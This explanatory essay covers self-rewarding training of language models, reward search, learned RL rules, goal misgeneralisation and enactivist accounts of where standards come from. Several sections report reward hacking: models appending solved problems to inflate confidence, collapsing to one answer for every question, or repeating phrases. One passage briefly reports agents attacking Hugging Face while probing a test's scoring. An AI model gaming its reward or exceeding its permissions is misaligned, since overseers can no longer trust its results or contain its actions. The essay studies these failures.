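| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
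| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty gave slightly worse results in mathematics but clearly better results in programming, which the training did not cover. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reward encourages the model to explain its reasoning before it answers.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Before training, it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. Much of the gain must therefore have come from learning to give a usable answer at all, since the model can hardly have learned arithmetic from scratch by becoming more confident.

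The reward also depends on which version of the model measures confidence. When a frozen copy of the original measured it, the model learned after about 100 updates to append a different, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. The model did not learn to do this when the scorer changed along with it. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, with longer training, self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps even in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only model in its tests that remained stable under majority voting.

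### Problems that the model writes for itself

A model that writes its own exercises doesn't need a collection of questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. It might write a short program that multiplies two numbers, choose 17 and 24 as the input, and try to predict what the program will print. The researchers started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and gave them no training problems. One system they list for comparison was trained on 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems.

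The model chooses the particular goal, but a Python executor, an ordinary program that people built to run code, provides the correct output for checking the result. The executor will print 408 however often or confidently the model predicts 398. He and colleagues therefore classify Absolute Zero's reward as external.

R-Zero, also from 2025, has no executor. A proposer model writes questions, and a solver model learns from its own majority vote. As He and colleagues describe it, the proposer is rewarded most when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the questions from being too easy or too hard. This resembles the autotelic agents that prefer goals they reach some of the time, and it has a similar weakness. If a question has two possible answers and the solver is 50% confident, its majority vote is no better than a coin toss. The proposer would then be rewarded most for the questions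 the system is least able to grade. The problem is milder when the other votes are spread over many answers, because half of the votes is then a clear lead. An ambiguous question can also split the solver's votes without teaching it anything.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the idea to agents that search for information. Its proposer and solver start from the same model and train without human-written questions or answers, but they depend on an external search environment. Search results, like the Python executor's output, can differ from what the model would have predicted.

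### Coin tosses as rewards

An improvement after self-training does not prove that the model's grades were informative. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

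The review sets out three explanations. The first concerns *clipping*, the training algorithm's limit on how far it can change a token's probability at once. Clipping may favour habits that are already common in the model, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help Qwen with mathematics. The second is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers. The third is that the model's strength matters and clipping has too little effect to be important. The question is still open, partly because the studies used different models and prompts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the format of the prompt can substantially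 change the scores of Qwen's mathematics models even before training.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model could already do. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens, but the outcome still depended sharply on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The input can bring out useful behaviour, and some of the random updates then happen to reinforce it.

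These findings considerably weaken some of the evidence for self-grading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 from majority voting, but in a different experiment random rewards produced more than half that gain on the same test. AIME 2024 is also older than this model, so the model may have been trained on its problems. Llama-3.1-8B's 15.1-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence, since random rewards did little for Llama models. In Zhao and colleagues' own set-up, random rewards used as a control caused a collapse, whereas self-certainty produced stable gains. The model's own signals therefore seem to contain real information, though the largest gains probably overstate how much.

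### Collapse after early gains

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, kept training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes to see how long it would improve. They used three collections of math problems and measured accuracy on separate tests. With each collection, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy, and with two of them the model did about as well as one trained on correct answers. With the third, a set of more than 17,000 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped to near its maximum.

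The model had learned to produce a string of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) contains a milder example, in which a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave 0 as its final answer. Errors shared this widely do not cancel out across a batch.

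This is the self-delusion that Russell and Norvig worried about, and majority voting makes it easier. The rewarded answer changes whenever the model's most common answer does, whereas a chess program can't change what counts as a win. Shafayat and colleagues prevented this by collecting the original model's votes once and storing the winning answers. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good. Freezing the answers helped here, while freezing the scorer hurt in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because a stored answer stays the same whatever the model writes, but a frozen scorer still responds to every token the model adds.

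Two other remedies worked. One was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could select without labels by how strongly the votes agreed. The other was to stop training when performance peaked, using the true answers to about 1% of the DAPO problems to detect the peak. This second remedy brings back an external evaluator, although it requires very few true answers.

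He and colleagues tested how far self-grading can scale, comparing five rewards on a small Qwen3 model. Accuracy first rose and then fell with all five, and careful tuning mostly affected when this happened. Even under the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The failures took different forms:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually.
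- A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003.
- Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a model can easily predict a phrase that it has just written.

With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more it began to game the reward. Small sets seem safer because the model's answers to each problem soon agree, leaving it nothing more to learn before its general habits have changed much. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The stability of small sets may be why training on a short exam, as Zuo and colleagues did, works better than training on a large collection.

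He and colleagues also timed how long seven models could train on their own votes before fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. This collapse took 14 to 195 steps under deliberately harsh settings. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training with true answers, so the time to collapse indicates how much useful knowledge a model had at the start.

They conclude that better engineering cannot remove the limit. Their theorem and experiments support this for rewards that come only from a model's own probabilities, but most of the experiments used a model with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. A stronger model might improve for longer before it collapsed, but it would still receive the highest reward for giving the same answer to everything.

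### Improvement without new information

It may seem impossible for a model to learn anything from grades that it produced itself. One reason it can is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Shafayat and colleagues credit Yuda Song and colleagues (2025) with formalising this as the *generation–verification gap*. The gap is the difference between how good a model's answers are after it has selected among them by its own check and how good they are before:

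gap = accuracy of the selected answers − accuracy of all answers

In the example with five votes, selecting the majority answer raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, a gap of 8 points. For the model that is right 40% of the time, the gap is −8 points, so training on the selected answers would make the model worse.

In Countdown, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. Four numbers can be arranged in 7,680 ways using the four basic operations and brackets (some of them equivalent), but checking a proposed solution takes only three steps of arithmetic. The puzzle contains all the information needed to determine the answer, so the model can find it by searching and checking. Training then makes the model more likely to find such solutions on its first attempt.

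For many questions, a model has no independent way to check its answer. If it wrongly gives 1862 as an obscure composer's birth year, it can check the date only against the same memory that produced it. It will probably grade the answer as correct, and training on that grade will make it more confident in the mistake. A library or search engine could supply the right date, but that would be new information.

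The other reason is that a model often has abilities it rarely uses. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.2% on arithmetic but could do far more. A model that already reasons well in one attempt out of four can learn to do so nearly every time, which raises its score without teaching it a new method. Self-training works less well when the underlying ability is weak. When Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest.

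### Can a language model evaluate itself?

Rafiee and Sutton's claim is too strong if taken literally. In the Countdown experiment, a model judged its own solutions without labels or a checking program and improved by learning from those judgments. Majority votes and confidence are cruder forms of evaluation, but they also distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance on many questions. Even if the model learned to check arithmetic from human text, it can now check its own answers, just as a person who learned arithmetic at school can check a sum without a teacher.

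When the answer a model gives most often is wrong, neither voting among its answers nor its confidence will generally reveal the mistake, and training will tend to reinforce it on that question. The systems that avoid this problem use something that does not depend on the model's own judgement, such as a Python executor, a search engine or a small set of true answers. External evaluation is therefore necessary for some questions and for long training, but not every time a model's answer is evaluated.

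Rafiee and Sutton also ask whose criterion it is, and the answer to that is clearer. Researchers chose to count agreement or confidence as success because they hoped it would go along with being correct. The model that answered 0 met the criterion in its reward and failed only by the standard of correctness, which was not part of that reward. The researchers could apply that standard because they knew the true answers.

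## Reward functions and goals produced by training

Nearly all the machines described so far learn by a criterion that somebody wrote, even if it was only a formula for novelty or a rule for counting votes. But a criterion can also arise without anyone writing it. A program can search through reward functions and keep the one that makes its learners do best, or a system can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

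### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto's work on selecting rewards, mentioned in the first section, treats the choice of a reward function as a search problem. Singh and colleagues start with a *fitness function* F, which scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its meals. The agent doesn't learn from this score. It learns from a reward function r, and the *optimal reward function* is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness:

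r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and E is the average over such histories. The search for r* consists of two nested loops:

1. The outer loop picks a candidate reward function and gives it to a new agent in a random environment.
2. In the inner loop, the agent spends its life learning how to get more of that reward.
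3. The outer loop works out the agent's fitness, then repeats the process in other environments and takes the average.
4. After trying many candidates, the outer loop keeps the one with the highest average.

The obvious candidate is a reward for exactly what F counts, but it can do very badly. In a later paper, Singh and colleagues simulated a bird on a grid of nine squares, whose three rows are corridors with walls between them. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it without standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird's reward for taking an action is

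r = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term therefore rewards doing something it hasn't done lately. The outer loop searches for the best weights a and b:

| Reward | a | b | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| For eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
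| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Under the best reward, doing something for the first time in ten steps earns 0.89, about six times what eating earns. A bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck. It plans as if its present observations told it everything relevant, so it expects worms where it has found them before and doesn't search the other corridors systematically. Rewarding it for doing things it hasn't done recently keeps it moving from one corridor to the next. The small reward for eating is still necessary, because without it the bird would eat a worm only by accident.

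In the 2009 paper's first experiment, an agent gained fitness only from eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best function rewarding only eating also penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. With much larger penalties, the agent focused so much on avoiding thirst that it didn't eat often enough.

Rewards for such intermediate things make up for an agent's limitations. An agent with a long enough life, a good learning method and complete information about its surroundings could do well with a reward for fitness alone. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe the task as choosing internal goals for an agent that serve the designer's goals. The search found the weights 0.147 and 0.989, but the researchers chose to measure fitness in worms and supplied the two terms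 that the search could combine. Without the second term, no choice of weights would have made the bird explore persistently and systematically.

### A learning rule found by machine

An outer search can also find an agent's learning procedure, which people normally design and write as equations. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced these equations with a neural network, the *meta-network*. The meta-network receives an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent should change its behaviour and predictions.

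In most methods, the designer decides what an agent predicts, such as the total reward to come. Oh and colleagues also gave their agents some predictions with no assigned meaning, leaving the search to determine how they were used. The meta-network began with random settings, so at first it could not train agents usefully. The outer loop then trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and estimated how small changes to the meta-network would affect their performance. Suppose one such change would raise a number inside an agent by 0.2, and each increase of 1 in that number adds 3 points to the agent's game score. The change would then add about 0.6 points, so the outer loop adjusts the meta-network in that direction.

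Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then froze it and used it to train new agents in two collections of games that it had not encountered. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, using all three collections, and tested both rules on three further games, including NetHack, which looks quite different from an Atari game. The discovered rules beat or roughly matched the best existing methods, and the results improved as the researchers added more varied environments. Some of the predictions without assigned meanings turned out to forecast large rewards and how undecided the agent would be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had reported an earlier version of the idea, in which a rule found in toy environments also worked on Atari games.

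This is strong evidence that a machine can discover how to learn, but people still defined what counted as success, because they had set the game rewards that the outer loop used to score agents.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) also used randomly generated games instead of ones designed by people. A network with random settings determines how the situation, a list of 32 numbers, changes when the agent takes one of four actions. A second random network selects a preferred action in each situation. A third gives the resulting situation a score between −1 and 1, so no person decided which situations were worth reaching. The reward is half that score, minus 0.5 if the agent didn't take the preferred action.

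Gaspard trained a new rule on sixteen such games, using the procedure of Oh and colleagues. Agents that learned with this rule did better than agents that learned with its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. In Acrobot, one of those six, an agent loses a point for every step until it builds up enough momentum to reach a goal. Agents averaged −499 with the untrained rule, close to the worst possible −500, and −227 with the trained one. DQN, a standard method that people designed, scored −82 and also did better than the trained rule on most of the other games. Gaspard reports a single discovery run with far less experience than Oh and colleagues used, so the results can't show how good such a rule might become.

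Even here, Gaspard chose which random games to use, keeping only those in which a standard learner could beat simple strategies, such as always taking the same action. His outer loop also treated more reward as better, whatever the reward was for.

### Where the regress ends

The outer search that finds a reward function or a learning rule needs its own criterion. Singh and colleagues could have added a third loop to choose the fitness function, but that loop, and any loop added above it, would also have needed a criterion.

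| Search | What the outer process changes | What decides which versions remain | Who decided that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird and the worms | The reward function | Worms eaten | The researchers |
| Disco57 | The learning rule | Rewards in Atari games | The researchers and the games' designers |
| *GREMLIN* | The learning rule | Rewards drawn at random | Gaspard, who chose how to draw them |
| Simulated birth and death | The reward function | Which creatures live and reproduce | Nobody ranks the creatures, but researchers wrote the rules of their world |

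The last row is the simulation from *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, described in the first section. If there was too much food, evolution stopped, presumably because creatures could survive with almost any reward function. When food was scarcer and moved from time to time, the creatures evolved smaller rewards for moving. Their rewards for poor or poisonous food were less stable than those for normal food.

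Survival seems to be a criterion of this outer process only in a stretched sense of the word. A pebble outlasts a sandcastle without being more successful at anything, and nothing in the simulation ranks a surviving reward function above an extinct one. If this is right, the regress can end in a process that has no criterion. Standards first appear in the creatures, because a creature's reward function makes some things better than others for that creature. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that nature defines no reward function for living things and that evolution must have produced their preferences.

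The regress therefore need not end in a human choice. In a computer simulation, people still choose the conditions, and the food supply affects which rewards evolve. But choosing conditions is different from choosing a standard. A researcher who halves the food supply may not know how the creatures' reward for moving will change until the simulation has run. Once researchers know the connection, they can adjust the food supply to get the reward they want, and they are then breeding the creatures to their own standard.

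Engineers still have a good reason to use a score. A process that keeps whatever survives may produce creatures that are good only at surviving in a particular simulation, which is seldom what anyone wants.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The gap between a reward and the criterion used to select it is useful when an outer loop selects the reward, but a gap can also arise by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

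Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The "intended objective" was to get the coin, and the "behavioural objective", the goal that best fit the agent's actions, was to go right. The reward contained no mistake. Unlike the vacuum-cleaning agent that dumps out its dirt, which scores highly on a badly chosen measure, this agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

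A program that moves at random also misses the coin, so the definition has to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues use an agent's path to calculate the probability that it is pursuing a goal rather than following an arbitrary set of instructions. In a small grid world, they considered an agent that had always found its goal on one square and went there even after the goal had moved. The probability that this agent was pursuing a goal was above 99.9%. It was only 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started from another square. They admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

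Even in CoinRun, the agent's exact goal is hard to identify. The agent was rewarded for getting coins. Its training used an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic rated positions near the end wall highly, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. To test whether the actor was aiming for those positions, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. An actor with that goal would have stopped at the wall, but this one kept running right, straight through it, in all 114 cases.

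In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well, just as the four cards in the puzzle could be grouped by colour or by shape, so the choice depended on the network's built-in biases. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if somebody meant the agent to collect lines.

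An agent may also come to value a means to its reward. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it had collected.

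Langosco and colleagues compare this with people, who tend to care more about food and love than about leaving descendants, even though evolution selected them for the latter. They expect such substitutes to be common, because a substitute is often easier to learn than the real objective and brings rewards more often. The bird also did better with a substitute than with the outer loop's measure. But the outer loop tested the bird's reward in the world where the bird would use it, whereas the CoinRun agent never encountered a level during training where going right failed.

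Training on more varied levels greatly reduces the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agents pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that learned to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels, though the agent continued to learn while playing them. The first two remedies require someone to think of the difference between "go right" and "get the coin" during training. Nobody can vary everything in training, so other substitute goals may go unnoticed.

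### Preferences in language models

CoinRun's researchers had to infer a goal from the agent's movements, whereas researchers can ask a language model questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) investigates whether language models merely repeat opinions or have consistent values of their own. It has a model choose between outcomes described in words and tests whether the choices fit a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number so that the model prefers the outcome with the higher one. Fitting this function resembles fitting the reward model in the second section, with the language model's choices in place of the contractors'.

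A model that prefers a new hospital to a protected forest, the forest to a cancelled debt, and the cancelled debt to the hospital has no utility function, because no three numbers assigned to these outcomes could produce this cycle. Three outcomes form three pairs, which allow eight sets of choices. Only two of these are cycles, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would still look consistent 75% of the time. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking about once in 9.7 million attempts. Consistency across many outcomes is therefore good evidence that the choices are not random.

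*Utility Engineering* reports that more capable models made more coherent choices. It concludes that changing a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it, and proposes methods to measure and alter the underlying utilities.

Coherence is weaker evidence of values than it may appear. A program that always picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly coherent. The wording of a question and the order of its options can also affect the answer. Suppose a model picks the hospital 90% of the time when it is listed first and 20% when it is listed second. The average, 55%, suggests a slight preference for the hospital, although the order affected the choice far more. A forced choice also makes an indifferent model appear to have a preference.

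In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell studied which cultures' values language models express. The models' apparent preferences varied with the format of the questions, and small changes in method could substantially alter the results. Researchers should therefore check whether a preference survives rewording before they attribute it to the model, although these findings do not show that models have no stable preferences. A better test still would be whether the model acts on the preference, since it could state one consistently without acting on it.

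After agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how a test scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. If so, the agents had an aim that nobody wanted them to have, but they were trying to learn the test's criterion and had not replaced it with one of their own.

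### Acquiring a goal and revising a standard

These results make it plausible that training can give a system a goal nobody intended. But the CoinRun agent did not set its own standard of success. The layout of the levels and the biases of its network determined that it would move right. The agent never considered both the coin and the end of the level and chose the latter.

A language model might have a stable preference for forests over hospitals that came from the text it learned from, from the contractors who compared its answers, or from a side effect of training on something else. Its developers may be surprised by the preference and find it hard to remove, but that doesn't show that the model chose it. A person can also acquire a taste for sweet tea in childhood and find it hard to give up without having chosen it.

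The person can decide that the taste is bad for their teeth and try to change it. To revise a standard, a system must be able to judge it bad by another standard and use that second standard to change the first. The bird in the corridors lacks this ability. If the researchers put every new worm at the end of the same corridor, the bird would still receive reward for visiting the other two. It could learn where the worms were, but it couldn't reduce the weight of 0.989 that makes it look elsewhere. The outer loop could reduce that weight by running the search again and counting worms.

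An engineer could build the outer loop into the bird, so that it counted its own worms and adjusted its own weights. The bird would then revise its reward using a count that it couldn't revise, so the regress would reappear inside a single agent. People may avoid the regress because no single standard permanently overrides the others. Someone may give up sugar for their health, and later risk their health for a friend. A machine could perhaps have several standards and use each to correct the others. Russell and Norvig's objection would also apply to it, since the standards might gradually shift to fit whatever the machine already did.

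None of the experiments with rewards or coins tests for this kind of revision. To show it in CoinRun, an agent that had long run to the end of the level would have to start collecting coins because of something it had found out, without any change in its reward. When agents in the actual experiments pursued the coin more reliably, it was because people had moved the coins during training.

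## Self-maintenance as a source of standards

The program for a simulated bird that looks for worms runs equally well whichever reward its weights produce. A living cell's survival depends on what it does, because it has to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart. The enactive school, whose idea of autonomy Rafiee and Sutton borrowed, holds that standards come from this need to rebuild.

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which can last without doing anything, an organism lasts only by taking in matter and replacing its own parts. It can therefore fail to last, and nobody outside it has to define the failure. Sugar is then good for the organism, and poison bad, even if no observer judges them so.

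### A cell that makes its own wall

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system that produces and maintains itself *autopoietic*, from the Greek for "self-making". In 1974, they and Ricardo Uribe published a simple computer model of such a system. Particles drift on a grid. A catalyst joins pairs of particles into links, the links bond into a chain, and the chain may close into a ring around the catalyst. Loose particles can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and any unattached links can't. Every link eventually decays and leaves a gap. The catalyst keeps making links inside the ring, and one may drift into the gap and repair it. If the catalyst escapes first, the repairs stop and the ring falls apart.

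The catalyst makes the wall, which keeps the catalyst where it is useful. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes the same circle in a real cell. The cell's chemistry makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in a suitable internal fluid. The fluid stays suitable only because the cell's membrane, which is made of proteins and fats, controls what goes in and out. Biologists and philosophers call this *organisational closure*, meaning that each part that directs the cell's processes depends on other such parts and helps produce at least one of them.

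Closure requires more than keeping a process going. A candle flame sustains itself for a while by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make its wick. Jaeger distinguishes a flame, which only uses up its fuel, from an organism, which uses the energy to build the structures that will direct its next round of chemistry.

### Why persistence is not enough

Suppose a cell dies when its sugar store reaches 0, and the store is now at 40 units and falling by 5 a minute. The cell is as alive at 40 units as it will be at 10, so autopoiesis alone gives it no reason to act before it dies. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) therefore adds a second condition, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits within which it can survive, and it acts to turn a dangerous tendency into a safe one. An adaptive cell would respond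 to the falling sugar level by swimming in search of more while it still had several minutes to live.

Adaptivity turns a yes-or-no condition into a graded standard, since a level of 40 is better for the cell when it is rising than when it is falling. A system that is autopoietic but not adaptive does even less than a planner, which at least checks whether it has reached its goal.

Barrett, a critic of the enactive account, asks whether it restores real purpose to biology or only explains why organisms seem to have purposes. He also asks whether a standard that only forbids things can be enough. The need to survive gives a person a reason not to walk off a cliff, but it doesn't determine whether they should spend the afternoon playing chess or gardening.

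Some enactive researchers answer that a pattern of behaviour can also maintain itself. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call this *sensorimotor autonomy* and trace the idea to a proposal by Di Paolo in 2003. Someone who takes a walk every day keeps up the fitness and the inclination that make the next walk likely. If they stop for two months, the habit may disappear. A habit can therefore succeed or fail at continuing, much as a cell can, and a robot could have habits without a metabolism. Self-maintaining habits would account for standards that have little to do with survival. But smoking also sustains itself, so a habit can succeed at continuing without being good for whoever has it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe developments in this area as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it.

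### Jaeger's argument about relevance

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, makes the stronger claim that algorithms cannot judge what is relevant, because nothing is good or bad for them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in detail, starting from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between *small worlds* and *large worlds*. Chess is a small world because its rules settle which moves are legal in any position, even though the number of possible games is astronomical. An organism lives in a large world, where nobody has listed what might matter and most signals are scarce or ambiguous.

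When a cook smells smoke, the pan may be relevant, or the neighbour's barbecue, or a fire alarm with no battery, and no list of what might be relevant is complete. A program could search for the most relevant feature, but it would first need a list of features and a way to score them. Choosing those is also a problem of relevance, which would need another search, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a vague situation can't be turned into a definite problem just by following an algorithm. In their view, organisms can do this because they have their own goals, which come from having to keep themselves alive.

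This idea is attractive because it could settle how to sort the four coloured cards, which unlabelled data could not. For an animal that could eat red cards but not blue ones, colour would be the right way to group them. Rafiee and Sutton make the general point that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, and that an agent's needs determine which resemblances matter.

Jaeger's argument makes one claim about what programs can do and another about ownership. The first seems too strong. If a program had to settle relevance by an endless series of searches, it would never get anything done, yet coding agents regularly work out from a vague complaint which part of a large program is causing the fault. Their series of searches ends at a starting point that training gave them, just as a bacterium's ends at its receptors, which respond to only a few chemicals. In Brain Inspired's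 *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger says that there has been no progress at all on the problem of relevance since the 1950s. He would call the coding agent's success mimicry of human judgment. He says that his case rests on how such machines work and not on experiments, but that would mean no success by a machine could count against it.

The claim about ownership doesn't depend on the endless series of searches. A bacterium's receptors help keep it alive, whereas the coding agent had no stake in the quiz program it repaired. This is the original enactive argument, and good performance by the agent doesn't weaken it.

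### Living matter or the right organisation?

*Functionalists* hold that something is a mind because of how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. They reply to the enactive school that if organisational closure gives a cell its standards, anything with the same organisation should have standards too, including a metal machine.

Jaeger writes that life differs from other matter in "organization rather than composition", and in the Brain Inspired interview he agrees that people could in principle build a device that maintains itself. He thinks it would need a radically different design from today's computers and that nobody is close to building one.

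His main objection is to software. Computer designers keep programs as separate as possible from hardware, so that the same program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation. The enzymes that read its DNA are made by reading DNA, and they work only after folding in the cell's fluid, a step the DNA doesn't specify. The 1974 simulation reproduces how the wall and catalyst depend on each other, but the computer running it depends on neither, so when the simulated ring falls apart, the computer carries on calculating a grid with no ring on it.

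Functionalists often support their view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. Jaeger rejects it in *The Cyborg Myth*, arguing that nobody could write a complete list of what a neuron does, because a neuron's activity depends on its history and surroundings and includes keeping itself alive. This is a good reason to doubt the replacement would work, but it doesn't show that a different self-maintaining machine is impossible.

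Other biologists see less of a boundary between organisms and machines. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) treats a goal as a state that a system steers towards, which at the lowest level is a set point. It gives examples of living tissue reaching the same end by different means. The wall of a newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells. When experimenters gave newts extra copies of their genes, the cells grew larger and fewer of them built the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself to leave a channel down the middle. The Noema essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* also opposes a sharp division, although it credits cells and tissues with goals and preferences.

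The newts are good evidence that pursuing a goal doesn't require a brain, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require life, because newt cells are alive. Pezzulo and Levin's definition also gives a thermostat a goal, though a very small one. The definition leaves open whether the temperature matters to the thermostat or only to the householder.

### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one of the first machines meant to keep itself stable, the *homeostat*, in 1948. It had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The position of each magnet set the current that its unit sent to the others, and these currents moved the other magnets. Depending on how the units were connected, the magnets either returned to the middle after a push or swung further and further out. When a magnet passed its limit, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which changed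 how the unit responded to the currents. Ashby had given these settings random values. The switching continued until all four magnets settled.

The four switches had 390,625 (25⁴) possible combinations, and Ashby didn't have to know which would work. He could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the machine would search until it was stable again. He called this *ultrastability*. Unlike a thermostat wired backwards, the homeostat replaces feedback that makes it unstable.

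It is tempting to say that the homeostat changed its own organisation. In a paper of 1962, Ashby argued that no machine can do this unaided. Let s be the positions of the magnets and f the rule that determines what they do next:

next s = f(s)

Suppose that f gives way to a different rule, g. If something outside the machine caused the change, the machine didn't reorganise itself. If the machine's own condition caused it, then s was not a full description of the machine. The full description also includes the switch settings, k:

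next (s, k) = F(s, k)

The rule F covers both the switches and the magnets, and it includes the instruction to move a switch whenever a magnet passes its limit. F was the same before and after the change. A machine can therefore appear to reorganise itself only to someone watching part of it. The regress of criteria had the same form, since each loop that revised a reward needed a criterion it did not revise.

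Ashby's argument is sound, but it doesn't separate machines from animals. The laws of chemistry stay the same while a tadpole turns into a frog, so the same reasoning applies to the tadpole if those laws fix what it does next. The argument rules out only a standard with no fixed process underneath it, and probably nobody has such a standard. Kiverstein and colleagues report that some enactive researchers deny that organisms are systems of this kind, because embryos and metamorphosing insects pass into new kinds of order that nobody could have predicted. Ashby could answer by adding more variables to the description. Enactive researchers would then have to show that no finite list of variables is ever complete, which is close to what Jaeger claims about models of living things.

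The homeostat also shows that stability is weak evidence that a system sets its own standards. Ashby chose the limits, and the machine would have suffered no harm if a magnet had stayed beyond its limit all day.

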